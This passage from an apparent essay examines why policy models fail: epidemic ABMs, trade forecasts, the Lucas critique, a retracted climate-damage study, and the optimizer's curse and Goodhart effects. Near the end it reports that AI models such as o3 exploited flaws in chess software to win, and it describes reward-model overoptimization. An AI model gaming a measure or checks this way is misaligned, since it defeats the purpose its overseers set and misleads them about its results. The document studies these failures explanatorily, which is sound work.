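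Most of these models build on the Austrian one, so their successes are not independent. Testing in 38 countries helps, because a model tuned to the peculiarities of Austria would probably fail elsewhere. But those tests are not independent either, since recessions such as that of 2008–09 hit most of the countries at the same time.

### Edmonds's challenge

Economic backtests do not show whether anyone has used a social simulation to predict something before it happened. In November 2019, after a discussion at a social simulation conference, the modeller Bruce Edmonds and two colleagues, Gary Polhill and David Hales, publicly asked for documented examples. People could nominate their own published work or anyone else's.

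Edmonds reported the response in *Predicting Social Systems*, a forum thread. One person sent a possible example, but it explained data that were already known. Edmonds had also begun searching the literature and had not yet found a convincing case. Many COVID-19 models existed by then, but their teams kept adjusting them to the latest data, which he considered closer to explanation than prediction.

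The appeal drew only one reply, which is fairly strong evidence that advance predictions were rare, because modellers had every reason to put forward a good example and knew their own work better than anyone. It is weaker evidence that ABMs cannot make such predictions, because few modellers had tried. The appeal may also have missed some successes, since companies and ministries may keep theirs private and Edmonds had only started his search.

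The first Swedish projection met Edmonds's requirement of being made in advance. The team published its figures before the outcome was known and wrote that a divergence from reality would expose errors in the data or in the understanding of the disease. This was a proper test, which the model failed. The economic forecasts meet the requirement only partly, because they were backtests and their modellers had the benefit of hindsight.

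### Why these models are hard to test

In the six-person example, suppose researchers know only that outbreaks average 2.8 infections. That average fits a virus that always spreads at home and spreads at work with probability 0.31. It equally fits a virus that spreads with probability 0.6 at home and 0.84 at work. Closing workplaces would prevent 0.8 infections in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Counting more outbreaks of the same kind would make the average more precise, but researchers would need to know who infected whom, or observe an actual closure, to tell which case is right.

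Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found the same problem in a realistic epidemic simulation. Several sets of assumptions produced plausible numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of people who had been infected and were now immune. The number of immune people largely determines how big the next wave will be, so models that matched the past equally well would have led to different advice about reopening. Koenen and colleagues varied only four assumptions and describe the resulting variation as a lower bound.

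Additional detail can make this worse. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a simple epidemic model with one that has extra parameters for transmission. Reasonable changes to the extra parameters affected the results more than switching to the simple model did on average. The paper concludes that the more complex model offers little for setting policy. That conclusion is too strong for questions that need the detail, such as whether to close schools or offices, but for a national total the simple model may well be as good.

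More events would help to distinguish between the possibilities, but comparable ones are scarce. Ferguson and colleagues had to go back to the 1918 influenza to find a new respiratory virus of similar severity. A daily death count provides hundreds of numbers, but they follow a fairly smooth curve that can be largely described by a start date, a growth rate and a turning point. By contrast, researchers could backtest experience curves on 50 technologies and thousands of forecasts.

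Chance also limits what a test can show. CovidSim runs with identical inputs differ by about five days in the date of the national peak, and for a single town the timing is uncertain by months. Rice and colleagues say the model can reliably predict that local outbreaks will occur somewhere, but not which town will have one. Whether a prediction for one town turns out right or wrong is therefore little or no evidence about the model's accuracy.

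Some of the difficulty comes from avoidable poor practice. *[In]Credible Models* (2024) cites a review of ABMs used in policy-making since 2000 that found little validation and no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it. Reviewers of COVID-19 models also found little documentation. Imperial has released a rebuilt version of the code for its prominent Report 9 model, but not the original. Rice and colleagues noticed that the input file for one of the report's scenarios left out the university closures that the report describes.

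*[In]Credible Models* recommends that modellers record their tests in a plan from the start, and that governments accredit a model for a specific use, as the US Coast Guard does, then check afterwards how it performed. It gives the example of officials who trusted a fishery model that overestimated how fast cod reproduce. The resulting overfishing nearly wiped out North Atlantic cod. Accreditation would make somebody responsible for asking which of a model's predictions have been tested, although it would not increase the number of epidemics available to test them on.

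### Mechanisms that other models leave out

Defenders of ABMs value them for showing how something could happen, even when the models can't predict whether it will. J. Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley argued in 2009 that economics needs ABMs because models with one representative household leave out the differences between people and the ways they affect one another. In an ABM, a market crash can develop from ordinary behaviour, for instance when falling prices force some investors to sell and their sales push prices down further. A model that assumes markets always clear at sensible prices would not reveal this risk.

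Report 9 projected that isolating cases, quarantining their households and shielding people over 70 for three months would reduce deaths by about 49%. With school and university closures added, the projected reduction was only about 30%, although peak demand for hospital beds fell further. Rice and colleagues found the reason in the simulation. Closing schools keeps young people from catching the virus, so few of them are immune when schools reopen. Infections then surge among the young, and when the shielding ends, the virus reaches older people, who are much more likely to die.

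An official can check the reasoning behind this result one step at a time, without trusting the 49% or the 30%. The reasoning shows that a measure can reduce infections now and increase deaths later. It also shows that the best policy depends on the goal, because the package with the fewest deaths was not the one with the lowest demand for beds. Whether the later increase in deaths would happen in reality depends on assumptions that the simulation could not test, above all that the measures end after a few months and that no vaccine arrives before the later waves.

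However, an ABM can show only the consequences of the rules its modeller has written. The Swedish team could have let simulated people become more careful as deaths rose, but their first model left this out. Ferguson and colleagues had named spontaneous changes in behaviour as a major uncertainty a month earlier, so the mechanism was already known. The modellers needed an estimate of its strength, which nobody had yet.

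## Why the models failed, and whether models learned from data escape the same causes

Whether a model learned from data would do better than the older models depends on why the older models failed. Better data on people's movements would have improved the first Swedish projection, but more trade data would have done little for the NAFTA forecasts without changes to the models' equations.

### Five causes of failure

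The failures have five main causes, and a single forecast can suffer from several of them.

| Cause | Example | Data that could cure it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing mechanism | CGE models only scaled up existing trade, so they missed the growth in little-traded products | Cases in which the mechanism operated, if the model is flexible enough to represent it |
| A parameter that the data cannot pin down | The same outbreak totals fit a virus that spreads mostly at home and one that spreads mostly at work | A different kind of data, such as who infected whom |
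| A wrongly specified policy | NAFTA forecasters had poor estimates of the quotas and product rules that restricted trade | Better records of the policy itself |
| A trend that changed | A scenario with a huge expansion of coal became implausible as renewables got cheaper | Data from after the change, which come too late for the forecast |
| Behaviour that changes with policy | Firms respond differently to a tax credit that they expect to end | Data from many different policies |

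A model has a structural error if it lacks a mechanism it needs or includes one it shouldn't. Unlike a wrong parameter, a structural error can't be fixed by changing the model's parameter values. For example, under Armington's rule, imports that start at zero stay at zero whatever the elasticity. The cost floors that kept solar power expensive in climate models were also a structural error, because they were something the models should have left out.

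Modellers often look for errors by varying parameters or swapping one standard assumption for another, but neither check is likely to reveal a missing mechanism. Kehoe and colleagues note that common alternative specifications hardly changed the results for the Spanish tax reform, just as the NAFTA models had performed similarly to one another. They infer that a model's success depends on describing the policy correctly and choosing the right elasticities. But none of the NAFTA models had a mechanism for little-traded products.

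In climate economics, the choice of mechanism can matter more than any single number. Suppose that a year one degree hotter than usual reduces output by 1% (an invented figure). If output recovers once the heat has passed, a permanent degree of warming leaves the economy 1% smaller than it would have been. If the loss is permanent and each hot year takes off another 1%, the economy is 39% smaller after 50 years. To tell the two cases apart, economists have to check whether growth rebounds after a hot year, and a rebound of one percentage point is easy to miss among other influences on growth.

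Economists have not settled whether warming lowers the level of output, slows its growth, causes occasional catastrophes or does some of each, as Somaiya and Holden explain in *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?* (2026). They find that uncertainty about how warming affects the economy contributes more to the range of GDP forecasts than uncertainty about the climate itself. The usual damage functions also leave out how people adapt.

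Trade economists have far more data and still do not agree on the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade falls when tariffs rise. *The long and short run of trade elasticities* (2023) puts it at 0.76 in the short run and about 2 in the long run, after 7 to 10 years. *The dynamics of trade elasticity* (2025) gets a long-run value of 1.9 with standard methods. Using the same data but correcting for the gradual response of trade and the staggered introduction of the tariffs, it gets 3.7 and finds that trade settles within about 15 months.

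Part of the disagreement may persist because the trade elasticity has no single value. *The dynamics of trade elasticity* suggests that trade adjusted so quickly because firms expected the trade-war tariffs to be temporary. If the response to a tariff depends on how long people expect it to last, the elasticity is partly a result of policy.

### The Lucas critique

A relationship has policy invariance if it stays the same when policy changes. Policy simulations normally rely on this property, because the modeller changes the policy in the equations and leaves the rest alone. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the large macroeconomic models of the time lacked it. Those models described the economy with an equation of the form

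$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy, $e$ stands for random shocks and $\theta$ is a set of fixed numbers describing behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. But people decide how much to spend or invest partly by what they expect, and their expectations depend on how the government behaves. Lucas therefore replaced $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule by which the government sets policy. A new rule changes the behaviour, so a model fitted under the old rule may be wrong about the new one.

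One of Lucas's examples was the tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962 to encourage firms to buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each one as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy sooner.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas assumed that each year capital costs a firm 14% and machines lose 15% of their value. Having the machine for a year costs the firm the price plus 14%, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year.

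| Situation | Price plus 14% | Value after a year | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit now or later | 114.0 | 85.0 | 29.0 |
| Permanent credit | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Credit now, none next year | 102.6 | 85.0 | 17.6 |
| No credit now, one chance in five of a credit next year | 114.0 | 83.3 | 30.7 |

A permanent credit saves the firm only $2.90, because next year's buyers will also get new machines at a discount, which lowers the resale value of the firm's used machine. A credit that is about to end saves much more. In a case Lucas considered more realistic, the credit lasts for one year and then disappears for five years on average. Firms invest less in the years without it, hoping for its return. When it returns, their cost falls from $30.70 to $17.60. This saving of $13.10 is 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit, and in Lucas's model investment responds in proportion.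 If the government offered the credit often but always briefly, the saving would be about 7 times that from a permanent credit.

Lucas calculated these ratios rather than measuring them. The calculations assume that firms know the odds and adjust fully within a year, and he expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller. But an estimate from a period of permanent credits would clearly understate the effect of a temporary credit. More data from that period would have made the estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to the temporary credit's effect.

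Lucas called the models' short-term forecasting success unquestioned and attributed it partly to forecasters' repeated corrections. When an equation had predicted too much for several quarters, they lowered its constant. Wharton's forecasts with these corrections were more accurate than those from the published version of its model. Such corrections can keep a model up to date with changing behaviour without explaining the change. Frequent retraining can do the same for a machine-learned model, so accurate current forecasts are not evidence that its relationships would hold under a different policy.

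Keynesian economists questioned whether changes in expectations explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Their doubt is reasonable, because Lucas's argument shows that behaviour can change with policy but not by how much, which has to be measured case by case.

### Tariffs and exchange rates

A lower American tariff and a stronger dollar have the same immediate effect of making an Irish firm's exports cheaper relative to American products, and standard trade models treat the two alike. Fitzgerald and Haller (2018), in *Exporters and shocks*, tested this with data on Irish firms. In the long run, exports rose by 2 to 5% for every 1% cut in tariffs but by only 0.6 to 0.8% for every 1% improvement in the real exchange rate, which is the exchange rate adjusted for price levels.

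In an earlier version of the study, Fitzgerald and Haller (2017) attribute the gap to what firms expected. Governments had agreed most of the tariff cuts in 1994 and phased them in by 2005, so exporters could count on them, which made it worthwhile to spend money on advertising and finding customers. Exchange rates are much harder to predict. When they simulated firms that invest in customers this way, the firms' export revenue responded nearly four times as strongly to a pre-announced tariff cut as to a movement in the exchange rate. In the Irish data, the revenue of existing exporters responded six times as strongly, so the mechanism could account for much of the gap, though perhaps not all.

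Suppose a modeller has data only on temporary swings in the exchange rate. Imports respond to these with an elasticity of 1.5, but to permanent tariff changes with an elasticity of 4 (both figures are invented). The fitted model predicts that abolishing a 10% tariff will raise imports by 15%, because $1.1^{1.5} = 1.15$. They actually rise by 46%, because $1.1^{4} = 1.46$. Increasing the data from 100 swings to 10,000 might narrow the margin of error on the estimated elasticity from 0.3 to 0.03, but the forecast would still be 15%. Testing the model on withheld swings would not reveal the mistake either, because the model predicts swings correctly.

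The error matters even more if the government asks the model for the best policy. Suppose it wants the tariff that raises the most revenue. If other prices stay the same, revenue from a tariff $t$ is proportional to

$$t\,(1+t)^{-\sigma}$$

which is highest at $t = 1/(\sigma - 1)$. With the fitted elasticity of 1.5, the model recommends a tariff of 200%. With the true elasticity of 4, the best tariff is 33%. At 200%, imports would fall by about 99% and the government would collect less than a quarter of what it could have had.

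A learned model could avoid this mistake if its data included permanent tariff cuts and a sign distinguishing them from temporary swings, such as a signed treaty. It would then estimate an elasticity of 1.5 for the swings and 4 for the treaty cuts. But the estimate of 4 holds only while firms believe that treaties last. If the government abandons two agreements, firms may treat the cuts in a third as temporary.

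Some evidence from the United States suggests that this kind of belief matters. Merendino and Monacelli (2026) estimated the effects of American tariff changes since 1990 and let those effects vary with how uncertain people were about whether the trade regime would last. Over the whole period, higher tariffs reduced economic activity and weakened the dollar. When uncertainty was low, higher tariffs raised activity and strengthened the dollar, as textbooks predict. A model fitted to the average of the period would therefore get even the direction of these effects wrong under a stable regime. The evidence comes from one country and relies on an estimate of uncertainty, which can't be observed directly.

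Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of policies that follow an announced rule. If the public understands the rule, economists can estimate from past data how behaviour varies with it. He thought no existing or "conceivable" future model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. His solution requires data from periods with different rules, and a country may keep the same rule for decades. Even a million observations of households under one tax system include no examples of how they behave under another.

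### The case for learned models

Learned models have advantages over the models in the historical record. A modeler who uses Armington's rule assumes in advance that trade grows in proportion to existing trade. A neural network trained on product-level data could learn that trade in little-traded products tends to grow fastest, even if nobody had thought of it. Forecasts based on simple patterns in data have been more accurate than elaborate theory for both export growth and solar costs.

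A learned model can also use data that older models ignored, such as surveys of individual households over many years, and machine-learning researchers routinely test their models on withheld data. An early test of that kind on trade agreements might have shown governments that they shouldn't rely on the industry forecasts.

Language models may partly answer Lucas's critique. An equation fitted to past investment has no input for what firms believe about next year's taxes. A language model playing the part of a firm can take the whole policy announcement as input, including the date a tax credit ends. Its training text also includes a lot about how people and firms reason about the future. In principle, it could therefore predict different responses to a temporary and a permanent credit, even if no government in its training data had tried that exact policy.

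That last argument is a hypothesis about what language models can do, so it needs to be tested on the effects of policies. Flexibility also does not make a learned model's forecast an estimate of a causal effect.

### What tests of language models cover

The evidence on whether language models can predict the results of experiments is mixed. GPT-4 ranked effects well in the study by Hewitt and colleagues, while the smaller models that Li and Ji tested misjudged how large effects were. These findings are compatible, because a model can rank effects roughly correctly and still misjudge their size.

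Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to test something closer to policy analysis with *PolicySimEval*, a benchmark of 20 full policy-modelling tasks with expert-written solutions and 265 smaller tasks. The best system, which combined GPT-4o with web search, scored 24.5% on the full tasks. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the expert's, not whether predictions about real policies came true, so a false forecast in familiar phrases could outscore a correct one in different words. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model and much weaker than current ones, so the low score is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

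Even perfect predictions of experiments would not be enough for national policy. Suppose that 1,000 people are looking for work and employers have 500 vacancies. Researchers train ten of the jobseekers, and seven of them find jobs, compared with about half of the others. The training appears to raise a person's chance of a job by 20 percentage points. The government then trains all 1,000. If employers still have only 500 vacancies, half the jobseekers find work, as before. A language model that had predicted the experiment exactly would be wrong about the national programme by 20 points. (In reality, better-trained workers might lead firms to create some jobs.)

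The experiment changed the prospects of ten people but not the job market, whereas a national policy also changes wages, prices and the behaviour of everyone else. CGE models calculate these wider effects, so a simulation of individual people needs some model of markets around it. A combination of the two, like the one Mi and colleagues built, can have more realistic households and still contain the old errors about industries.

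Survey answers are even less direct evidence of what people will do under a policy. People can say how they would react to a new tax without having to pay it, and they may act differently once they see how their neighbours and employers respond. A model that reproduces survey answers can be useful for drafting a public message, but a finance ministry needs to predict how people will behave.

Past reforms make poor tests of language models because the training text contains the reforms' outcomes. Asking a current model to forecast NAFTA's effects as if it were 1992 would partly test its memory. Unpublished experiments avoid this problem, but the results of national reforms are public. Researchers could record a model's predictions before a reform and wait for the results, or use a model whose training data end before the reform. Either way, they would collect results slowly, since comparable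 national reforms are much rarer than survey experiments.

### A climate-damage estimate from 1,600 regions

One estimate of climate damage had several of the supposed advantages of learned models, and it was found to be flawed after central banks had started to use it. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published it in *Nature* in April 2024. They fitted a regression to economic growth in about 1,600 regions, whereas many earlier studies had used whole countries. They also included daily swings in temperature and estimated from the data how long the effects of weather last. Their model was much simpler than a neural network, but it too relied on a large dataset instead of a detailed theory of how heat harms an economy.

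The projected income loss by the middle of the century averaged 19% compared with a world without further climate change, and the projected damage was $38 trillion a year. By 2100 the loss could reach 62%, about three times similar earlier estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, used the estimate in the fifth edition of its long-term climate scenarios. Banks and investors use these scenarios to assess their risks. According to Ortec Finance, which sells software for that purpose, the new damage function raised projected physical damage by mid-century to between two and four times its previous level.

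In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted with market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistical agency, so the data contained a large false jump between 1999 and 2000. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

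A single country could have this much influence because ordinary regression chooses parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors, so an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. The model also used the same parameters for every country, so a false link between Uzbek weather and Uzbek growth changed the projections for the rest of the world. In a CGE model calibrated country by country, faulty accounts for Uzbekistan would have distorted mainly the results for Uzbekistan and its trading partners.

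Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, raised a different problem. Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, pointed out that regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together. After the model had accounted for the weather, the remaining growth of two such regions still had an average correlation of 0.65. Kotz and colleagues had treated the regions as independent. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If $n$ regions all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as the average of

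$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent regions. The study had about 20 regions per country. With $\rho = 0.65$, they are worth about 1.5 independent ones. The exact loss of information about climate effects also depends on how much the weather differs within a country, but the uncertainty was clearly greater than the study had stated. In the original study, the outcomes for high and low emissions became statistically distinguishable in 2049. After Schötz's correction, they did not do so before 2100.

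The correlation can also undermine tests on withheld data. Suppose a country has a recession in an unusually dry year. If researchers withhold one of its 20 regions, the other 19 remain in the training data, and the model may learn that dry weather reduces growth. Its prediction then succeeds in the withheld region because that region had the same drought and recession. Schötz found this pattern in the climate model. Tests that withheld individual regions favoured larger versions with many climate variables, while tests that withheld whole countries or years favoured smaller versions, often with no climate variables.

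Kotz and colleagues revised their analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned a change of data source, controlled for more trends unrelated to climate and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The table combines figures from PIK's explanation and its *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

| Projection for mid-century | Original | Revised |
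|---|---|---|
| Average income loss | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Damage per year | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | about 6 times | about 5 times |

*Nature* judged the changes too substantial for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the error and says the authors will submit a new version for peer review. The same day, NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind and promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It noted that results that did not use the damage estimate were unaffected, and that it had already warned of other limitations in its documentation.

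The authors maintain that their main conclusions stand. In a statement to Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) lists three of them: climate change substantially harms the economy, the harm exceeds the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and poor countries that have contributed least to warming suffer most. Other research also finds substantial harm. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* says that the institute's own estimates, made with different data, agree with the retracted study in direction and order of magnitude. Bearpark and colleagues did not deny the damage either, since a loss of 23% would still be enormous.

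The size of the damage is less certain than the change from 19% to 17% suggests. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection, because regions that share an economy can move together however far apart they are. PIK replied that the correlations decay with distance, and that the researchers had also tried a version that groups regions by country. Both sides could be right, judging by Schötz's figures for the original model. Within a country, the average correlation was 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 for those farther apart. For regions in different countries, the averages were 0.17 and −0.02, respectively. Most distant pairs lie in different countries, so the average over all pairs can fall with distance even though distant regions of Russia or the United States remain closely linked.

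The comparison with the cost of emission cuts also treats a forecast as a causal effect. Outcomes under high and low emissions are hard to tell apart before mid-century, so much of the damage by then would happen under either policy. The benefit of cutting emissions is the difference between the two paths, and most of that difference comes later. Emission cuts may well be worth their cost, but a large total for mid-century damage does not show that they are.

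Peer review missed the errors, but Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code, which Schötz used to recalculate the results. A government that bought a proprietary learned model would not have this protection unless it insisted on access to the data and code.

### Which causes carry over

The second premise of the argument against optimizing a learned welfare model was that the causes of past errors also affect models learned from data. This is much more true of some causes than of others.

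Learned models are most likely to avoid the errors that come from a badly chosen equation. The growth of trade in little-traded products and the steady fall in solar costs were both visible in data before the forecasts failed. But even a flexible model cannot learn a mechanism whose effects do not appear in its data. In early 2020, anyone using a neural network would have had to guess the effect of social distancing, as the epidemic modellers did.

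Parameters that the data cannot determine remain a problem in learned models and are harder to notice. A network that learns only from outbreak totals may fit them well and still be wrong about where the virus spreads. Researchers can look for this problem by training several networks and comparing their predictions for a workplace closure. If the predictions differ widely, the data are not enough to determine the closure's effect, but networks that agree may still share a bias.

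A learned model needs a correct description of the policy as much as any other model does. Language models could help modestly by listing the quotas and product rules in a trade agreement's annexes that a modeller would otherwise leave out. Someone would still have to estimate how much each rule restricts trade.

A model trained on the past is also vulnerable when a trend changes. Retraining can update it afterwards, but decisions about power plants or pension systems have to be made before the new data are available. Training on data from rare conditions can help, as it did for Xu's networks, but only if a structural model can generate those data.

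The Lucas critique applies fully to a model trained under a single policy regime. Data from many countries and periods can weaken the critique, because they show how behaviour differs under different rules. How much they weaken it depends on the number of independent regimes, which is far smaller than the number of people or firms in the data. Countries that copy each other's tax systems and go through the same recessions add less information than independent ones would, as the regions of one country did in the climate study.

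## What optimization does to a model that contains errors

The third premise of the argument against optimizing a learned welfare model was that optimization selects for the model's errors. How much damage this does depends on the kind of error.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are right on average. In their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

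Real policies differ in value, so suppose there are 100 policies whose true values average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors have the same average and standard deviation and are independent of the true values. Both the errors and the true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A policy's score is its true value plus the model's error. The variances add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.5.

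Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is real. With averages of zero, the expected true value $v$ of a policy with score $s$ and error $e$ is:

$$E[v \mid s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Both variances are 1 here, so half the winner's score reflects its true value, which is about 1.8. The government will be disappointed but not harmed, because a policy picked at random would have been worth 0 on average. Its regret is also modest, because the best of the 100 policies is worth 2.5 on average, about 0.7 more than the winner.

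The winner's curse can arise even when the modelling is good. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in randomized online experiments, which companies use to decide which changes to launch. The changes companies select tend to have smaller effects than the experiments indicated. This bias grows with measurement noise and shrinks when the true effects are large.

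### Unfamiliar policies

The loss becomes serious when a model is much less accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose that 10 of the 100 policies are unlike anything in the data. Their true values follow the same distribution as those of the other 90, but the model's errors for them have a standard deviation of 5.

| | 90 familiar policies | 10 unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | $\sqrt{1+1}$ = 1.41 | $\sqrt{1+25}$ = 5.10 |
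| Average position of the top score, in standard deviations | 2.47 | 1.54 |
| Average top score | 3.49 | 7.85 |
| Real share of the score | 1/2 | 1/26 |
| Average true value of the top scorer | 1.75 | 0.30 |

An unfamiliar policy scores highest more than nine times in ten. Across all cases, the optimizer's choice scores 7.9 on average but is worth only about 0.4. Without the ten unfamiliar policies, the choice would have been worth 1.75 on average. Adding them to the list therefore removes about three-quarters of the gain, even though they are no worse than the rest on average.

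Whether 0.4 counts as harm depends on what the government would have done otherwise. Existing policies are usually better than random ones, because people have had time to correct the policies' worst faults. If the current policy is worth 1, the optimizer improves on it in the first example and makes things worse in the second.

In both examples the winner is better than a random choice. This holds whenever errors are independent of true values and all policies have the same expected value, because a higher true value never lowers a policy's chance of ranking first. Optimization can do worse than a random choice only if the errors favour bad policies.

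### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways a measure can fail like this into four kinds, which Gao and colleagues apply to AI training.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Policy example |
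|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores contain lucky errors | The 100 policies above |
| Extremal | A relationship in the data breaks down outside their range | A model fitted to tariffs below 10% scores a tariff of 200% |
| Causal | The measure goes along with the goal but does not bring it about | Making unemployment benefit harder to claim reduces claims without creating jobs |
| Adversarial | Somebody acts to raise the measure itself | Local offices adjust their reports to qualify for funds |

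The optimizer's curse is the regressional kind. The other three can make errors favour bad policies.

Extremal effects are worst when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes mathematical work on this by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and colleagues. If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, optimization remains useful. As the tail of the errors gets heavier, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

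For example, suppose one policy in a thousand scores well because of an error in the model, such as the assumption that people keep working however high the tax. The model gives such a policy a score of 20, but its true value is −10. The other policies are like the familiar ones above.

| Policies searched | Chance of including a gap | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
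| 100 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −10.0 |

Nine out of ten searches of 100 policies include no gap, and the winner is then worth 1.8 on average. The larger search is therefore usually better than the search of ten, even though its average result across all cases is worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a related selection problem and concludes that optimizing a flawed objective over a large set of outcomes leads to catastrophic results with high probability.

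### Values left out of the objective

A model can have this kind of gap even if its predictions are all correct. If its objective omits something people value, the objective overrates policies that sacrifice that thing. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, such an omission leads to an unlimited loss of welfare regardless of the optimization method.

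Suppose a society can divide 100 units of effort between income and clean air, and true welfare is the sum of their logarithms, but the objective being optimized includes only income.

| Income | Clean air | Score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.38 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.595 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.604 | 2.30 |

Raising the score improves welfare at first, because this society started with too little income. Later steps increasingly harm welfare while adding less to the score. The last step raises the score by 0.009 and lowers welfare by 2.3.

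The example assumes that income and clean air compete for the same effort, and that losing the last of the clean air is unboundedly bad. If the omitted value rises along with the measured one, leaving it out may do no harm.

*Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (Chen and You, 2026) used data from Hungarian classrooms to estimate how seating affects friendships and to search for better seating plans. Compared with random seating, the rule that maximized the number of friendships reduced weaker students' access to higher-achieving friends. A rule that maximized this access also increased the number of friendships. These results are predictions from a fitted model, not observations of reseated classes. They suggest that a designer who can include only one of two values in the objective should check how optimizing each one affects the other.

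The pandemic planner that cut relief payments is another case of an omitted value.

### People who respond to the target

Suppose a government distributes money with a model that infers poverty from reports by local offices. The offices then have a reason to exaggerate poverty in their districts, and some of the money goes to the districts whose offices do this best. Testing the model on earlier reports would not reveal the problem, because it arises only when the funding rule takes effect. The Lucas critique concerns the same weakness, though in Lucas's examples firms respond to a policy without trying to mislead anyone.

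AI systems can also manipulate a measure. Gao and colleagues thought that the models of 2022 were too weak to do so and warned that the paper's results might not hold for stronger ones. Maier and colleagues cite a later experiment in which researchers told AI models to beat a chess engine. Models such as OpenAI's o3 often exploited flaws in the chess software after inferring that they could not win legally.

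### Experiments with learned rewards

The best experimental evidence on optimizing a learned objective comes from training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has much the same role as a learned welfare model, but researchers can check the results in days.

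Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model, which they called the gold model, stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. One method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. As they increased the optimization, the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ it followed this curve:

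$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets the damage that builds up. The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance.

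Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, because a higher score would then always mean a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length when extra words no longer help.

The gold model only imitated human judgment, so the experiment could not detect cases where people would have disagreed with the gold model. A learned social welfare function can fail in the same way if it fits the data on people's choices but does not reflect what is good for them.

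Similar declines appear in recent experiments with newer models and training methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions. A weaker AI judge scored the answers against a list of criteria during training, and a stronger judge scored answers to separate questions every 20 steps. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Scoring each answer on a random subset of the criteria reduced the science decline from 21.5 points to as little as 16.4.

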